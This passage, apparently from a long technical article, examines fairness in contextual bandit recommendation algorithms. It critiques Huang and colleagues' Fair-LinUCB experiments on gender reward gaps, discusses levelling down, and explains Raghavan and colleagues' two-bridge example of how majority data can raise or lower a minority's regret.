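The order in which groups arrive could matter for a real service, where groups rarely sign up at an even rate. A teaching platform that starts in a mostly male engineering course and later opens to other departments would resemble the run with men first. In the simulation, the order still had a visible effect in the test phase, after LinUCB had trained on equal numbers of men and women.

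The simulation stopped after 5,000 users, so it does not show whether the gap would eventually shrink towards the small difference in best attainable reward. Theory does not guarantee that it would either, given a fixed α and a finite catalogue.

### How firm the numbers are

None of the three versions of the study, from 2020, 2021 and 2022, reports repeated runs or error bars for these results, so each row of the table above appears to come from a single run. A different sample of students or order of arrival might have changed the numbers, and the effect of training order suggests the change could be large.

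The conference version's noise experiment includes a run with no noise, which should be the same as the main experiment. This accidental repetition gives an idea of the variation between runs. The means were 0.807 for men and 0.838 for women, a gap of 0.031 compared with 0.037 in the main experiment. Mean regret was 0.048 instead of 0.050. The researchers do not comment on the discrepancy between the two runs. The table prints the gap as 0.029, which does not match its own two means.

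Two nominally identical runs differed by 0.006, as much as the whole gap in the control without gender match. The control is therefore compatible with no gap, as expected if gender match is the main cause. Small differences between other runs deserve little weight for the same reason. As noise rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the gap went from 0.030 to 0.047, 0.045, 0.023, 0.067 and 0.113. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with noise. The gap at the highest noise level supports this conclusion, but the drop to 0.023 shows how much the result of a single run can vary.

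Men still came out 0.012 ahead with the balanced catalogue, which is harder to reconcile with the explanation. That catalogue has 50 speakers of each gender, so a random video is equally likely to match a man or a woman, and the mix of speakers should favour neither.

A general advantage for men, such as more education, would explain this run but not the other two. Suppose the mix of speakers gives the same advantage to whichever gender has 70 of the speakers, and one gender also has a constant advantage. The gaps of 0.037 for women and 0.029 for men then imply an advantage of 0.033 from the mix and a constant advantage of 0.004 for women. Women should therefore have been ahead by 0.004 in the balanced catalogue, but men were ahead by 0.012, a difference of 0.016 from the expected gap.

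The group means are uneven too. Increasing the number of male speakers from 50 to 70 left men's mean at 0.824 but lowered women's from 0.812 to 0.795. With 70 female speakers instead of 50, women's mean rose by 0.027 and men's fell by 0.022.

The most likely explanation is chance variation in how the algorithm learned. If reordering the training users can move the gap by 0.033, an error of 0.016 in a single run is not surprising. A gap of 0.012 could also arise by chance with 1,000 users per group if individual rewards had a standard deviation of 0.2. But there may also be a real asymmetry, for instance if the balanced catalogue contained better videos with male speakers. Twenty runs per catalogue, each with fresh samples and a new order, would probably have shown which explanation is right, and a simulation of this size would have needed little computing time.

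The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Across the three versions, Huang and colleagues report eleven LinUCB runs with an unequal catalogue and gender match in the reward. Eight of these, including the noisy ones, had 70 female speakers, and three had 70 male speakers. In all eleven, the gender with more matching speakers had the higher mean. The runs are not independent, since they probably share many students and videos, but a consistent direction would be surprising if the catalogue had no effect. With little or no noise and mixed training order, the published gaps range from 0.029 to 0.037, but men led by only 0.006 when women came first in the training order.

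Later studies have not checked the exact numbers. Huang, Zhang and Wu (2021), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*, reused the same combination of census and video data and averaged their results over five trials. But they dropped gender match from the reward and did not run plain LinUCB on these data, so their results cannot confirm or refute the gap of 0.037. Guo and colleagues (2025) found evidence outside this simulation that maximising reward can widen a gender gap. On income data, a policy optimised on past records without a fairness constraint increased the gap between men and women from 0.003 to 0.165.

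### Why removing gender did not close the gap

A common first way to try to make an algorithm fair is to hide the sensitive attribute from it. Huang and colleagues did this with a version of LinUCB that they call Naive. They removed gender and every student feature whose correlation with gender exceeded 0.3. The removed features were the two gender indicators, being divorced, married or widowed, being a husband, having an administrative or clerical job, and earning less than $50,000.

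The gap barely changed, at 0.035 compared with 0.037 for ordinary LinUCB, and mean regret was 0.046 instead of 0.050. The 0.002 change in the gap is smaller than the 0.006 difference between the two nominally identical runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that removing gender and its correlates does not necessarily close a reward gap.

That conclusion is correct, but the experiment probably did not hide gender, because the published list of removed features does not include gender match. Anyone who knows the speaker's gender can work out the student's from this number. For example, if the speaker is a man, a match of 1 means the student is a man and a match of 0 means the student is a woman. LinUCB receives the match for every video before it chooses. With separate coefficients for each video, gender match is equivalent to the student's gender. With shared coefficients, LinUCB only needs to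 learn that a match is good.

The screening procedure missed this because it tested only features of the student, whereas gender match depends on both the student and the video. Extending the same test to all pairs of students and videos would not have been reliable. In the catalogue with 70 female speakers, the correlation between being a woman and having a match is 0.4, which is above the threshold. In a balanced catalogue it is zero, because women and men each match half the videos. Gender match would then pass the test, even though combining it with the speaker's gender reveals every student's gender.

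The regret figure confirms that Naive had access to gender in some form. A policy with no information about a student's gender would choose the wrong speaker for half of the students, whichever videos it preferred. Each mismatch adds 0.3 to regret, so that policy's average regret would be 0.15. Naive's average regret was only 0.046, so it mismatched at most about 15% of the test users.

Other features may also have helped LinUCB tell men from women. UCI lists separate values for husbands and wives in the census data's relationship field, and the researchers report removing only the one for husbands. The value for wives identifies some of the women but doesn't directly indicate the gender of single people, whereas gender match identifies everyone's gender.

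Removing gender match as well would have made the algorithm much closer to group-blind, but it would not have made the rewards equal. Without information about students' gender, the service's best policy is to show everyone the highest-rated video. If its speaker is a woman, all women but no men get the 0.3 for a match. Mean regret would be about 0.15, all of it among men, and the reward gap would be about 0.30, eight times as large as the gap LinUCB produced with access to each student's gender.

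## Fair-LinUCB: a penalty that closes the gap, and what it costs

Removing gender from the context left the reward gap almost unchanged, so Huang and colleagues also tried using gender to close the gap. Their algorithm, Fair-LinUCB, records each student's gender, tracks which group is ahead, and adjusts every video's score in favour of the group that is behind. In the main simulation, this cut the gap from 0.037 to zero. It also closed the gap with other catalogues, but both men and women received lower rewards than under LinUCB.

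### How the fairness term works

Fair-LinUCB estimates rewards and computes confidence widths as LinUCB does. It also stores the mean reward of each group so far, both overall and for each video. Each round then adds these steps:

1. Subtract men's overall mean reward from women's. Only the sign of the result matters: +1 if women are ahead, −1 if men are.
2. For each video a, compute its *bias* Δₐ, which is women's mean reward from that video minus men's.
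3. Compute Fₐ = −sign(overall gap) × Δₐ. When women are ahead, Fₐ is negative for videos that have given women more than men, and positive for videos that have given men more. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, Fₐ lies between −1 and 1.
4. Rescale Fₐ to γ × w × (Fₐ + 1)/2. Here w is the smallest confidence width of any video for the present student, and γ is a number the designer sets.
5. Show the video for which the estimate, the width and this fairness term add up to the most.

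Huang and colleagues call Fₐ a penalty, but after rescaling it works as a bonus between 0 and γw. A video that favours the leading group gets a smaller bonus than the others.

The term depends on the direction of the overall gap but not on its size, so a lead of 0.001 triggers the same adjustment as a lead of 0.1. The tolerance τ in the researchers' definition of fairness does not appear in the algorithm.

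### One choice by hand

Suppose women are ahead overall. Video A has a female speaker and has averaged 0.85 for women and 0.55 for men. Video B has a male speaker and has averaged 0.55 for women and 0.85 for men. F is then −0.30 for A and 0.30 for B. With γ = 3 and a smallest width of 0.10, the bonus is 3 × 0.10 × 0.70/2 = 0.105 for A and 3 × 0.10 × 1.30/2 = 0.195 for B. A man and a woman now log in.

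| | Man: video A | Man: video B | Woman: video A | Woman: video B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Confidence width | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| LinUCB's score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Fairness bonus | 0.105 | 0.195 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| Fair-LinUCB's score | 1.005 | 1.045 | 1.005 | 1.045 |

LinUCB would show video A to both students. It would choose A for the man because A's reward for him is uncertain, and for the woman because A looks best for her. Fair-LinUCB shows video B to both. If the estimates are right, the man gains 0.15 in reward and the woman loses 0.20.

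Fₐ depends only on past averages, so it is the same for both students. The width w can differ between students, which changes the size of the bonuses but not their order. A video that favours the better-off group therefore drops in the ranking for everyone, including the students it suits. Both switches in the example narrow the gap, but only the man's switch makes anyone better off. A term that used the arriving student's gender could have promoted video B only for men.

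The averages behind Fₐ are also crude. In the published pseudocode, each video's two group means start at zero. If only women have watched a video and their average reward is 0.85, its bias is 0.85, even if men would have gained just as much. Differences in education between a video's male and female viewers also count as bias, although no video can change them.

Because the overall means are cumulative, offsetting an early lead for women requires a later lead for men. Women who arrive late then receive lower rewards than men to offset an advantage that other women received earlier.

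### How much fairness pressure helped

Huang and colleagues tested five values of γ on the catalogue with 30 male and 70 female speakers. They report the reward gap and mean regret for each value, but give the two groups' mean rewards only for γ = 0 (plain LinUCB) and γ = 3. The other means in this table are estimates, based on mean regret and average reward adding up to about 0.871 in this simulation and on the assumption that women stayed ahead at γ = 1 and γ = 2.

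| γ | Mean regret | Reward gap | Men's mean reward | Women's mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.802 | 0.839 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.016 | about 0.823 | about 0.839 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.004 | about 0.834 | about 0.838 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.000 | about 0.790 | about 0.790 |

At γ = 1 and γ = 2, both the gap and the regret were lower than under LinUCB. Men gained about 0.03 at γ = 2, while women lost almost nothing. The penalty probably worked because LinUCB's poor choices had reduced men's reward about twice as much as women's, so steering men towards male speakers corrected many mistakes.

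It also means that LinUCB, as Huang and colleagues tuned it, was not on the best trade-off curve, where a smaller gap always requires more regret. LinUCB with a better-tuned α might also have had less regret, so the comparison does not show that adding a fairness term generally improves learning.

Raising γ from 2 to 3 removed the last 0.004 of the gap, but men lost about 0.015 and women about 0.019. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe γ = 3 as their best case because the measured gap is zero. The remaining gap at γ = 2 may have been noise, since it is smaller than the 0.006 difference between their two nominally identical LinUCB runs.

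### The same setting with other catalogues

The researchers then used γ = 3 with the other two mixes of speakers. This table compares each group's mean reward under LinUCB and Fair-LinUCB.

| Speakers | Men: LinUCB → Fair-LinUCB | Women: LinUCB → Fair-LinUCB | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 male, 70 female | 0.802 → 0.819 (+0.017) | 0.839 → 0.819 (−0.020) | 0.050 → 0.052 |
| 70 male, 30 female | 0.824 → 0.784 (−0.040) | 0.795 → 0.783 (−0.012) | 0.061 → 0.087 |
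| 50 male, 50 female | 0.824 → 0.709 (−0.115) | 0.812 → 0.709 (−0.103) | 0.053 → 0.162 |

With 70 female speakers, Fair-LinUCB raised men's reward by roughly as much as it lowered women's. With 70 male speakers, women were the worse-off group under LinUCB, and the penalty meant to help them lowered the reward for both groups.

The balanced catalogue had the smallest gap to begin with, 0.012, and closing it reduced each group's mean reward by more than 0.10. Mean regret tripled to 0.162. It would have been only about 0.15 for a service that always showed a top-rated video but chose the speaker's gender at random, with equal probability. These are single runs, but the loss is far larger than the variation between the LinUCB runs.

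Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a different γ might work better for these two catalogues, but they leave a method for choosing γ to future work. An analyst can find a better value in a simulation by comparing regret across runs, but the operator of a real service cannot do this because they do not know the service's regret.

Fair-LinUCB closed the gap between men and women but lowered both groups' averages, whichever group came first in training. With 70 male speakers and women first, both groups averaged 0.802 under Fair-LinUCB, compared with 0.822 for men and 0.816 for women under LinUCB. With men first, both averaged 0.789, compared with 0.834 for men and 0.795 for women.

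Fair-LinUCB did better in the noise experiment, which Huang and colleagues ran with 70 female speakers. Men had a higher mean reward than under LinUCB at every noise level. At a standard deviation of 0.3, men's mean reward rose from 0.777 to 0.810 and women's from 0.800 to 0.810. At 0.5, men gained 0.050 and women lost 0.038, which reduced the gap from 0.113 to 0.025 with no change in mean regret. The fairness term was therefore most useful where LinUCB was making many mistakes that lowered men's rewards.

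### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term *levelling down* for cases where either every group loses or only the better-off group does. They exclude losses that are necessary to help the worse-off group. The runs with 50 or 70 male speakers clearly fit this definition, since nobody gained. With 70 female speakers, women lost and men gained, but the results at γ = 2 suggest that most of the women's loss was unnecessary.

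Levelling down is easy to miss because researchers often report only the difference between groups. A gap of 0.000 looks the same whether both groups average 0.819 or 0.709. Mittelstadt and colleagues also found levelling down in prediction software. When they ran the introductory examples of two widely used fairness toolkits, both reached parity partly by worsening results for the better-off group. The most accurate way to equalise two groups' results is often to raise one and lower the other.

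Philosophers debate whether equality has value in itself. Derek Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, objected that if it does, a world in which everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than one in which some people are better off. Temkin, in *Egalitarianism Defended*, credits Parfit with naming this the "Levelling Down Objection". For the balanced catalogue, someone who values equality for its own sake must say that 0.709 for everyone is in one respect better than 0.824 for men and 0.812 for women.

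Parfit's alternative, the *priority view*, gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. It never recommends a change that harms everyone. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. He disputes the principle behind it, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they can accept that the equal outcome is better in one respect and still call it worse overall.

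There are practical arguments for parity too. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when an entrenched advantage blocks fair access to something scarce. If universities used scores from the video service to award a fixed number of places, lowering women's scores would improve men's chances of admission. Levelling down can also put pressure on institutions. Benton County in Oregon temporarily stopped issuing any marriage licences as part of a campaign for same-sex marriage.

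These arguments do not fit a service whose only purpose is to help students learn. Videos are not scarce, so showing a woman a worse one does not free a better one for a man. Mittelstadt and colleagues also warn that levelling down can express contempt for the people it is meant to treat equally. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, so Black residents gained formal equality but had no public pool to use.

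The risk also arises outside simulations. Meta agreed in a legal settlement to reduce demographic differences in who sees certain advertisements, including those for housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the differences measured under the settlement. But the system also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw these advertisements, an outcome the settlement's metrics did not prevent.

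### Goals that do not reward a loss

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. Lowering a group's result can never help meet a minimum. In their tests on census data, this approach raised the rate of positive decisions for women to the men's rate without reducing the men's, though it reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity methods did.

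Suppose the video service required a mean reward of at least 0.82 for each group. In the runs with 70 female speakers, LinUCB would fail because men averaged 0.802. Fair-LinUCB would pass at γ = 1 and γ = 2, but narrowly fail at γ = 3, where the groups' mean rewards were equal. The service could not meet a minimum above a group's best attainable reward, so it would need a rough estimate of that reward for each group.

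Another option is to maximise the reward of whichever group is worse off. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that this harms other groups only when necessary. It would favour γ = 2, where the lower of the two group means was about 0.834, compared with 0.819 at γ = 3. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a third option, which keeps equality as a goal but sets a minimum result for each group. If LinUCB's rewards were the minimums, the service would have to reject γ = 3 for all three catalogues.

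*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It* (2024) points out that a rule requiring groups to have *equal shares* of members above a minimum can still level down, because an algorithm can satisfy it by reducing the share in every group.

### What the regret theorem proves

Huang and colleagues also give Fair-LinUCB a theoretical guarantee. With high probability, its regret satisfies

R(T) ≤ (2 + Γ) × α_T × √(2dT log(1 + TL²/(dλ)))

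Here Γ is an upper limit on γ, α_T is the theoretical value of α after T rounds, d is the number of coefficients, L is an upper limit on the length of a context, and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty.

The proof changes one step of the argument for LinUCB. The fairness bonus is never negative, so the best video's expected reward is still at most its score, which is at most the chosen video's score. The chosen video's bonus is at most γ times the smallest width, and so at most γ times its own width. The regret of a round is therefore at most (2 + γ) times the chosen video's width, compared with at most twice that width for LinUCB.

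The proof of this bound adds a constant to the factor 2 that multiplies everything else in LinUCB's bound. With γ = 3, the bound is therefore 2.5 times LinUCB's, and the difference between them grows roughly with √T. All three versions of the study misleadingly describe the bound as worse than LinUCB's only by an "additive constant".

The theorem also assumes that all videos share one coefficient vector, while the published pseudocode fits a separate vector for each video. With separate vectors, d in the bound rises from 134 to 13,400. Regret is at most 1 per round, so regret over T rounds cannot exceed T, and a bound is informative only if it is below T. The simulation had 5,000 rounds, but even without its constants and logarithms, the d√T bound falls below T only after about 18,000 rounds with shared coefficients and about 180 million with separate ones.

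The theorem limits only regret, so it does not support the researchers' claim that Fair-LinUCB guarantees no reward gap. If the best videos give one group more reward than the other, an algorithm with sublinear regret cannot keep the two groups' rewards equal in the long run.

The fairness term loses influence as the algorithm collects more data, because w shrinks. In the worked example, F differs by 0.60 between the two videos, so with γ = 3 their bonuses differ by 0.9w. If the woman's estimated reward is 0.3 higher for video A, the difference in bonuses is too small to outweigh this once w falls below a third. Fair-LinUCB's choices therefore become more like LinUCB's. The designer could increase γ to compensate, but the theorem holds only if γ stays below a fixed limit.

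The main simulation could not reveal this problem, because men and women had almost the same best attainable reward and the runs were short. There is a small hint of it in the control without gender match in the reward, where Fair-LinUCB had a gap of 0.008, compared with 0.006 for LinUCB. The difference is within the variation between runs, but the fairness term did not remove the gap.

### Several groups, and fairness to individuals

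The 2022 journal version repeats the theorem, the claim about an additive constant and the results for γ and the three catalogues, but adds no experiments that test them further. Huang and colleagues also extend the method to attributes with more than two values, such as race, and to combinations of attributes, such as race and gender. The designer sorts all the groups into a privileged set and a protected set, and the algorithm compares the average rewards of the two sets.

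This can hide large differences within a set. If two protected groups of equal size average 0.9 and 0.7, their combined mean is 0.8. The algorithm would measure no gap between the protected set and a privileged group that also averages 0.8, although one protected group is well behind. Huang and colleagues did not test either extension.

Equal group means can hide unfairness to individuals. If half the women would each gain 0.2 in expected reward by being treated as men and the other half would each lose 0.2, the gains and losses cancel out in the average. In *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*, Huang and colleagues used a causal model to check Fair-LinUCB's individual decisions. They counted a decision as unfair if changing the person's sensitive attribute would have changed their expected reward by more than a set threshold.

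In a later paper, two of Fair-LinUCB's inventors describe it as a heuristic for fairness between groups. An average of 2,053 of its 5,000 decisions were unfair with a threshold of 0.1, and 602 with a threshold of 0.3. The later paper's algorithm, which considers only choices that pass the test, made no unfair decisions at either threshold. However, its total regret at the stricter threshold of 0.1 was 361, compared with about 250 for Fair-LinUCB.

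## Two bridges: how majority data can raise or lower a minority's regret

In the student simulation, men and women each did worse under LinUCB when the other gender came first in training, which suggests that a group's regret can depend on who else uses the service. To study this effect, Raghavan and colleagues define *minority regret* as the regret from the minority's own rounds. The *group externality* is the minority regret when an algorithm serves the minority alone, minus the minority regret when the same algorithm serves everyone. A negative value means the majority's presence makes the minority worse off.

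Data from the majority can raise the minority's regret, even though more data would seem to help any learning algorithm. Raghavan and colleagues construct a case in which this happens, and a nearly identical case in which the majority's data lower the minority's regret.

### A million drivers

A navigation service directs drivers to a destination across a river with two bridges, a top one and a bottom one. The majority, 95% of drivers, start where they can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5%, most can reach only the bottom bridge, and one in twenty can take either. The service knows which bridges each driver can take, but not which bridge is better.

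The context is (1, 0) for a trip over the top bridge and (0, 1) for a trip over the bottom one, so the two coefficients in θ are the bridges' mean rewards, which are the same for every driver. The better bridge has a mean reward of 0.5 and the other has 0.5 − 1/√T, where T is the total number of drivers. A reward might be 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late.

The best policy for everyone is to send drivers over the better bridge whenever they have a choice. Drivers without a choice cannot have any regret, so all the regret falls on the few minority drivers who can take either bridge. It arises only because the service is still learning.

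With T = 1,000,000, the bridges differ by 0.001. There are 950,000 majority drivers, 47,500 minority drivers who can take only the bottom bridge and about 2,500 who can take either. LinUCB's confidence width for a bridge with N observations is almost exactly α/√N. The table uses α = 2√log T (natural logarithm), about 7.4, the smallest value the theorem on this example allows. The counts and widths are from the end of the run.

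| | Minority alone | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Observations of the top bridge | about 2,500 | about 950,000 |
| Observations of the bottom bridge | about 47,500 | about 50,000 |
| Width for the top bridge | 0.149 | 0.008 |
| Width for the bottom bridge | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| LinUCB's choice for drivers who can take either | top | bottom |
| Minority regret if the top bridge is better | about 0 | about 2.5 |
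| Minority regret if the bottom bridge is better | about 2.5 | about 0 |

The widths differ by 0.115 in the first column and by 0.026 in the second. Both differences are far larger than the 0.001 difference between the bridges, and larger than the random error in the estimates, so LinUCB sends drivers who have a choice over whichever bridge it has observed less. When it serves the minority alone, that is the top bridge. Adding the majority's trips makes the top bridge the better observed of the two, so LinUCB sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge instead.

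If the top bridge is better, this switch raises the minority's regret by about 2.5, so the group externality is −2.5. If the bottom bridge is better, it lowers their regret by the same amount.

The effect depends on a large α. With α = 0.5, the value in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the majority's presence would give the bottom bridge a width advantage of only 0.0017. For on-time rewards, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.0023, so chance would often determine the choice.

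### What "order √T" means here

Raghavan and colleagues prove that the pattern in the table holds as T grows. If the top bridge is better, LinUCB's expected minority regret stays below a constant when the algorithm serves only the minority, but grows in proportion to √T when it serves everyone. If the bottom bridge is better, the results are reversed.

Minority regret of order √T can still be small, because the order describes only how regret grows with T. About T/400 drivers have a choice and each can lose at most 1/√T, so minority regret cannot exceed about √T/400. For a million drivers this limit is 2.5, or two to three extra late arrivals among 2,500 people. For 100 million drivers it is 25, spread over 250,000 people. Each of them can lose only a tenth as much, because the example uses a different pair of bridges for each T, and the difference between the bridges shrinks as T grows.

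The constant in the other half of the theorem is also large. With a million drivers, the terms in the proof add up to about 21, more than eight times the most the minority could lose. The bound is informative only above roughly 15 million drivers.

The proof of the constant bound follows the reasoning behind the table. Suppose LinUCB serves the minority alone and the top bridge is better. After a number of rounds proportional to log T, the drivers who must take the bottom bridge almost certainly account for at least 90% of trips. The bottom bridge then has at least nine times as many observations as the top one, so its confidence width is at most a third as large.

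Because α is at least 2√log T, an estimate is very unlikely to be off by more than half its width. The top bridge's score is therefore at least 0.5 plus half its width. The bottom bridge's score is below 0.5 plus one and a half times its width, and that added term is at most half the top bridge's width. LinUCB therefore chooses the top bridge and makes almost no further mistakes.

For the √T half of the result, Raghavan and colleagues show that LinUCB's data look almost the same whichever bridge is better. So if LinUCB nearly always picks the top bridge when that bridge is better, it must also pick it often when the other one is.

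A gap larger than 1/√T can do more harm under LinUCB. If the top bridge were better by 0.02, the bottom bridge's wider confidence interval would still outweigh the difference throughout a run with a million drivers, and the minority would lose about 50 instead of 2.5. A service could easily avoid that loss, although no such remedy exists at a gap of 0.001. With 950,000 trips over one bridge and 47,500 over the other, choosing the bridge with the higher average so far would keep the minority's total loss below 1.

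### Why no algorithm can match the better of the two runs

Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do as well as LinUCB with the majority's data when that data helps the minority, and also as well as LinUCB without it when it harms the minority. If each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm has expected minority regret of at least order √T, whether or not it uses the majority's data.

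They compare the full record of contexts, choices and rewards in the two cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily an observer could tell the two records apart, and is zero if they have the same distribution. Each trip adds at most 3.5 times the square of the gap between the bridges, or 3.5/T, to the divergence. Over T trips, the total is at most 3.5, however large T is. More drivers provide more evidence, but the gap shrinks as T grows, which makes each trip less informative by the same factor.

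With a divergence this small, every algorithm risks making one of two mistakes. It may send at least half of the drivers with a choice over the bottom bridge when the top one is better, or most of them over the top bridge when the bottom one is better. The probabilities of these two mistakes must add up to at least 0.015. Either mistake adds regret at least proportional to √T, so the expected regret must also be at least proportional to √T in at least one of the two cases.

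The proof guarantees very little, only about 0.0024 for a million drivers. A direct calculation for on-time rewards gives a more realistic figure. Suppose an algorithm knows that drivers arrive on time in 50% of trips over one bridge and 49.9% over the other, but not which bridge is which. Every trip is equally informative, whichever bridge it uses. After a million trips, the two possibilities are still only two standard deviations apart. An algorithm that used this evidence perfectly would choose the wrong bridge for about 26% of the drivers with a choice over the whole run, and minority regret would be about 0.65. With the minority's data alone, it would choose wrongly for about 44% of them, and regret would be about 1.1.

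Averaged over the two cases, the majority's data therefore help an algorithm that uses them well. They make no difference to LinUCB's average regret, because its regret is 2.5 in one case and about 0 in the other, with or without the majority. Its regret is low in the favourable case because it tends to choose the less-observed bridge, which happens to be the better one.

This also makes the impossibility result less surprising. One run of LinUCB sends nearly everyone with a choice over the top bridge and the other sends nearly everyone with a choice over the bottom one, so one of the two runs must favour the better bridge. To match that run every time, an algorithm would have to know in advance which bridge is better. By this strict standard, the result rules out an algorithm that never does worse because of the majority, but it does not show that majority data usually harm minorities.

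### When varied contexts help

In the bridge example, a trip over the top bridge provides no information about the bottom one. Raghavan and colleagues also study more varied contexts by adding a small random number with standard deviation ρ to every entry of every context vector, independently for each option and round. The context for a trip might then be (1.03, −0.08) instead of (1, 0), so its reward depends slightly on the second coefficient too. This is as if routes over one bridge shared some stretches with routes over the other.

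They measure diversity by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σxxᵀ, summed over the contexts x of the chosen options. It measures how much information the data contain in the direction they cover least. For a million identical trips with context (1, 0), it is zero. With ρ = 0.1, each trip over the top bridge adds about ρ² = 0.01 in the missing direction, so 100 of these trips provide about as much information on the bottom bridge as one trip across it. The 950,000 majority trips would provide about as much as 9,500 trips over the bottom bridge.

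Under these conditions, a service can use a *greedy* algorithm, which always picks the option with the highest estimate, without exploring deliberately. Raghavan and colleagues analyse versions that update their estimates once per batch of Y rounds, where Y must be at least of order 1/ρ², up to logarithmic factors. They prove that when such an algorithm serves everyone, its minority regret is at most Y times that of any other algorithm, plus a term of order √d/ρ². This bound holds whether the other algorithm serves the minority alone or everyone. The majority can then raise the minority's regret by at most this multiple and added term, which grow only logarithmically with T.

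The proof shows that the greedy algorithm collects enough information without deliberately exploring. Suppose another algorithm tries an option whose context x lies halfway between two contexts where the greedy algorithm has already observed rewards. Averaging the rewards from those two contexts and adding the right amount of random noise gives a number with the same distribution as a new reward at x. If a batch is diverse enough, the same method can simulate a reward at any context of ordinary size. After t rounds, the greedy algorithm therefore has at least as much information as the other algorithm had after t/Y rounds.

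The variation also makes near-ties between options less common. In the bridge example, every driver with a choice faces the same tiny difference between the bridges. With independent variation, the difference changes from driver to driver and is rarely very small. Under some further assumptions, this reduces the regret of both LinUCB and the greedy algorithms from order √T to order T^(1/3).

These guarantees concern how regret grows, so a minority could still lose a noticeable amount. With two coefficients and ρ = 0.1, Y is at least about 100 and the extra term about 140, even before logarithmic factors, while the minority in the bridge example could lose only 2.5. The greedy result also uses an easier standard than the impossibility result, because it averages regret over the possible values of θ before comparing the runs with and without the majority. If both cases in the bridge example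 are equally likely, LinUCB has no externality there by that standard either.

### When variation is not enough

To help an algorithm choose, variation has to change the difference between the options. A storm that slows traffic equally on both bridges changes both rewards but does not help a driver choose between them. In *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) study problems in which each round adds the same random numbers to every option's context. They prove that in some of these problems, even with only two options and two coefficients, no algorithm can avoid regret of order √T. The greedy algorithm still does nearly as well as any other.

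The contexts must also cover every coefficient. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) prove that for linear rewards with finitely many possible contexts and coefficients, the greedy algorithm has sublinear regret if each option's contexts span all dimensions and vary independently of the other options' contexts. Even very small variation is enough. Without it, there may be a *decoy*, their term for a false set of coefficients that correctly predicts every reward the algorithm goes on to observe but leads it to the wrong choice. With positive probability, the greedy algorithm then makes that choice forever.

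The bridge example has such a decoy when the service has data only from the minority. If the top bridge is better but its first few drivers arrive late, a greedy service may never send drivers there again. If the service also has data from the majority, it gets new data on the top bridge every day and the decoy disappears. Majority data would therefore protect the minority from a permanent mistake under a greedy algorithm, even though the same data can cause LinUCB to choose the wrong bridge for a time.

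Separate coefficients for each arm create a similar difficulty. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018), which introduced this way of modelling diversity, proves that a greedy algorithm can start without any data when all arms share the same coefficients. With separate coefficients, the algorithm first needs some observations of every arm.

### Letting the number of users grow without limit

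Baek and Farias call the bridge example "somewhat pathological" because the gap between the bridges depends on the number of drivers. They instead keep the bridges fixed as T tends to infinity and compare regrets divided by log T, the rate at which regret grows under the best algorithms for a fixed problem. They conclude that the majority can only help the minority on this scale.

Suppose the gap stays at 0.001 and the top bridge is better. The majority's presence still makes LinUCB send drivers over the bottom bridge, but the confidence widths keep shrinking. After about a billion drivers, the bottom bridge's advantage in confidence width falls below 0.001, and LinUCB starts choosing the top bridge. By then, about 2.5 million drivers have lost 0.001 each, or 2,500 in total. The total hardly grows after that, so its ratio to log T tends to zero.

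If the bottom bridge is better, the minority benefits from the majority's data for as long as the service runs. A service that sees only the minority must keep sending some drivers over the top bridge to check that it is worse. For rewards with standard deviation 1, the best algorithms need about 2/gap² × log T such trips, which is 2 million × log T for a gap of 0.001. Each trip adds 0.001 to the minority's regret, so the total is about 2,000 × log T and never stops growing. If the majority is also present, its drivers provide the same information without any regret, because they can only take the top bridge.

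*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) finds the same kind of benefit for an individual who learns from others. In linear contextual bandits, a user who sees everyone else's contexts and rewards can have constant regret under certain conditions, while the others continue to explore. Seeing only the contexts or only the rewards is not enough.

The two results about the bridges are compatible because they treat the gap between the bridges differently. Raghavan and colleagues choose the gap after the number of drivers is set, so they can always find two bridges so similar that the majority's presence still matters at the end. Baek and Farias keep the gap fixed while the number of drivers increases, and the harm eventually stops growing.

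Which result is more relevant depends on how long a service runs relative to how similar its options are. With a gap of 0.001, a service for the minority alone would need about 19 billion arrivals, counting the majority's, before enough drivers with a choice had arrived to make 2 million × log T test trips. Any navigation service with a million users is far short of that many arrivals, so the asymptotic result is a poor guide to what its minority will experience. But when the bridges are this similar, no single driver loses much.

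*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) studies groups that share data over T rounds. Every group chooses an arm in each round and sees all the groups' rewards, and the goal is to keep the largest regret of any group low. Sharing data doesn't help if the groups have no arms in common. If G groups all have the same K arms, the best possible bound on the largest regret falls from order √(KT) to order √(KT/G), so 100 groups could reduce it to about a tenth. The paper's algorithm, Col-UCB, comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible bound for any pattern of shared arms. Sharing cannot worsen the best possible bound, because each group could always ignore the others' data, but LinUCB has no such safeguard in the bridge example.

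### When places are limited

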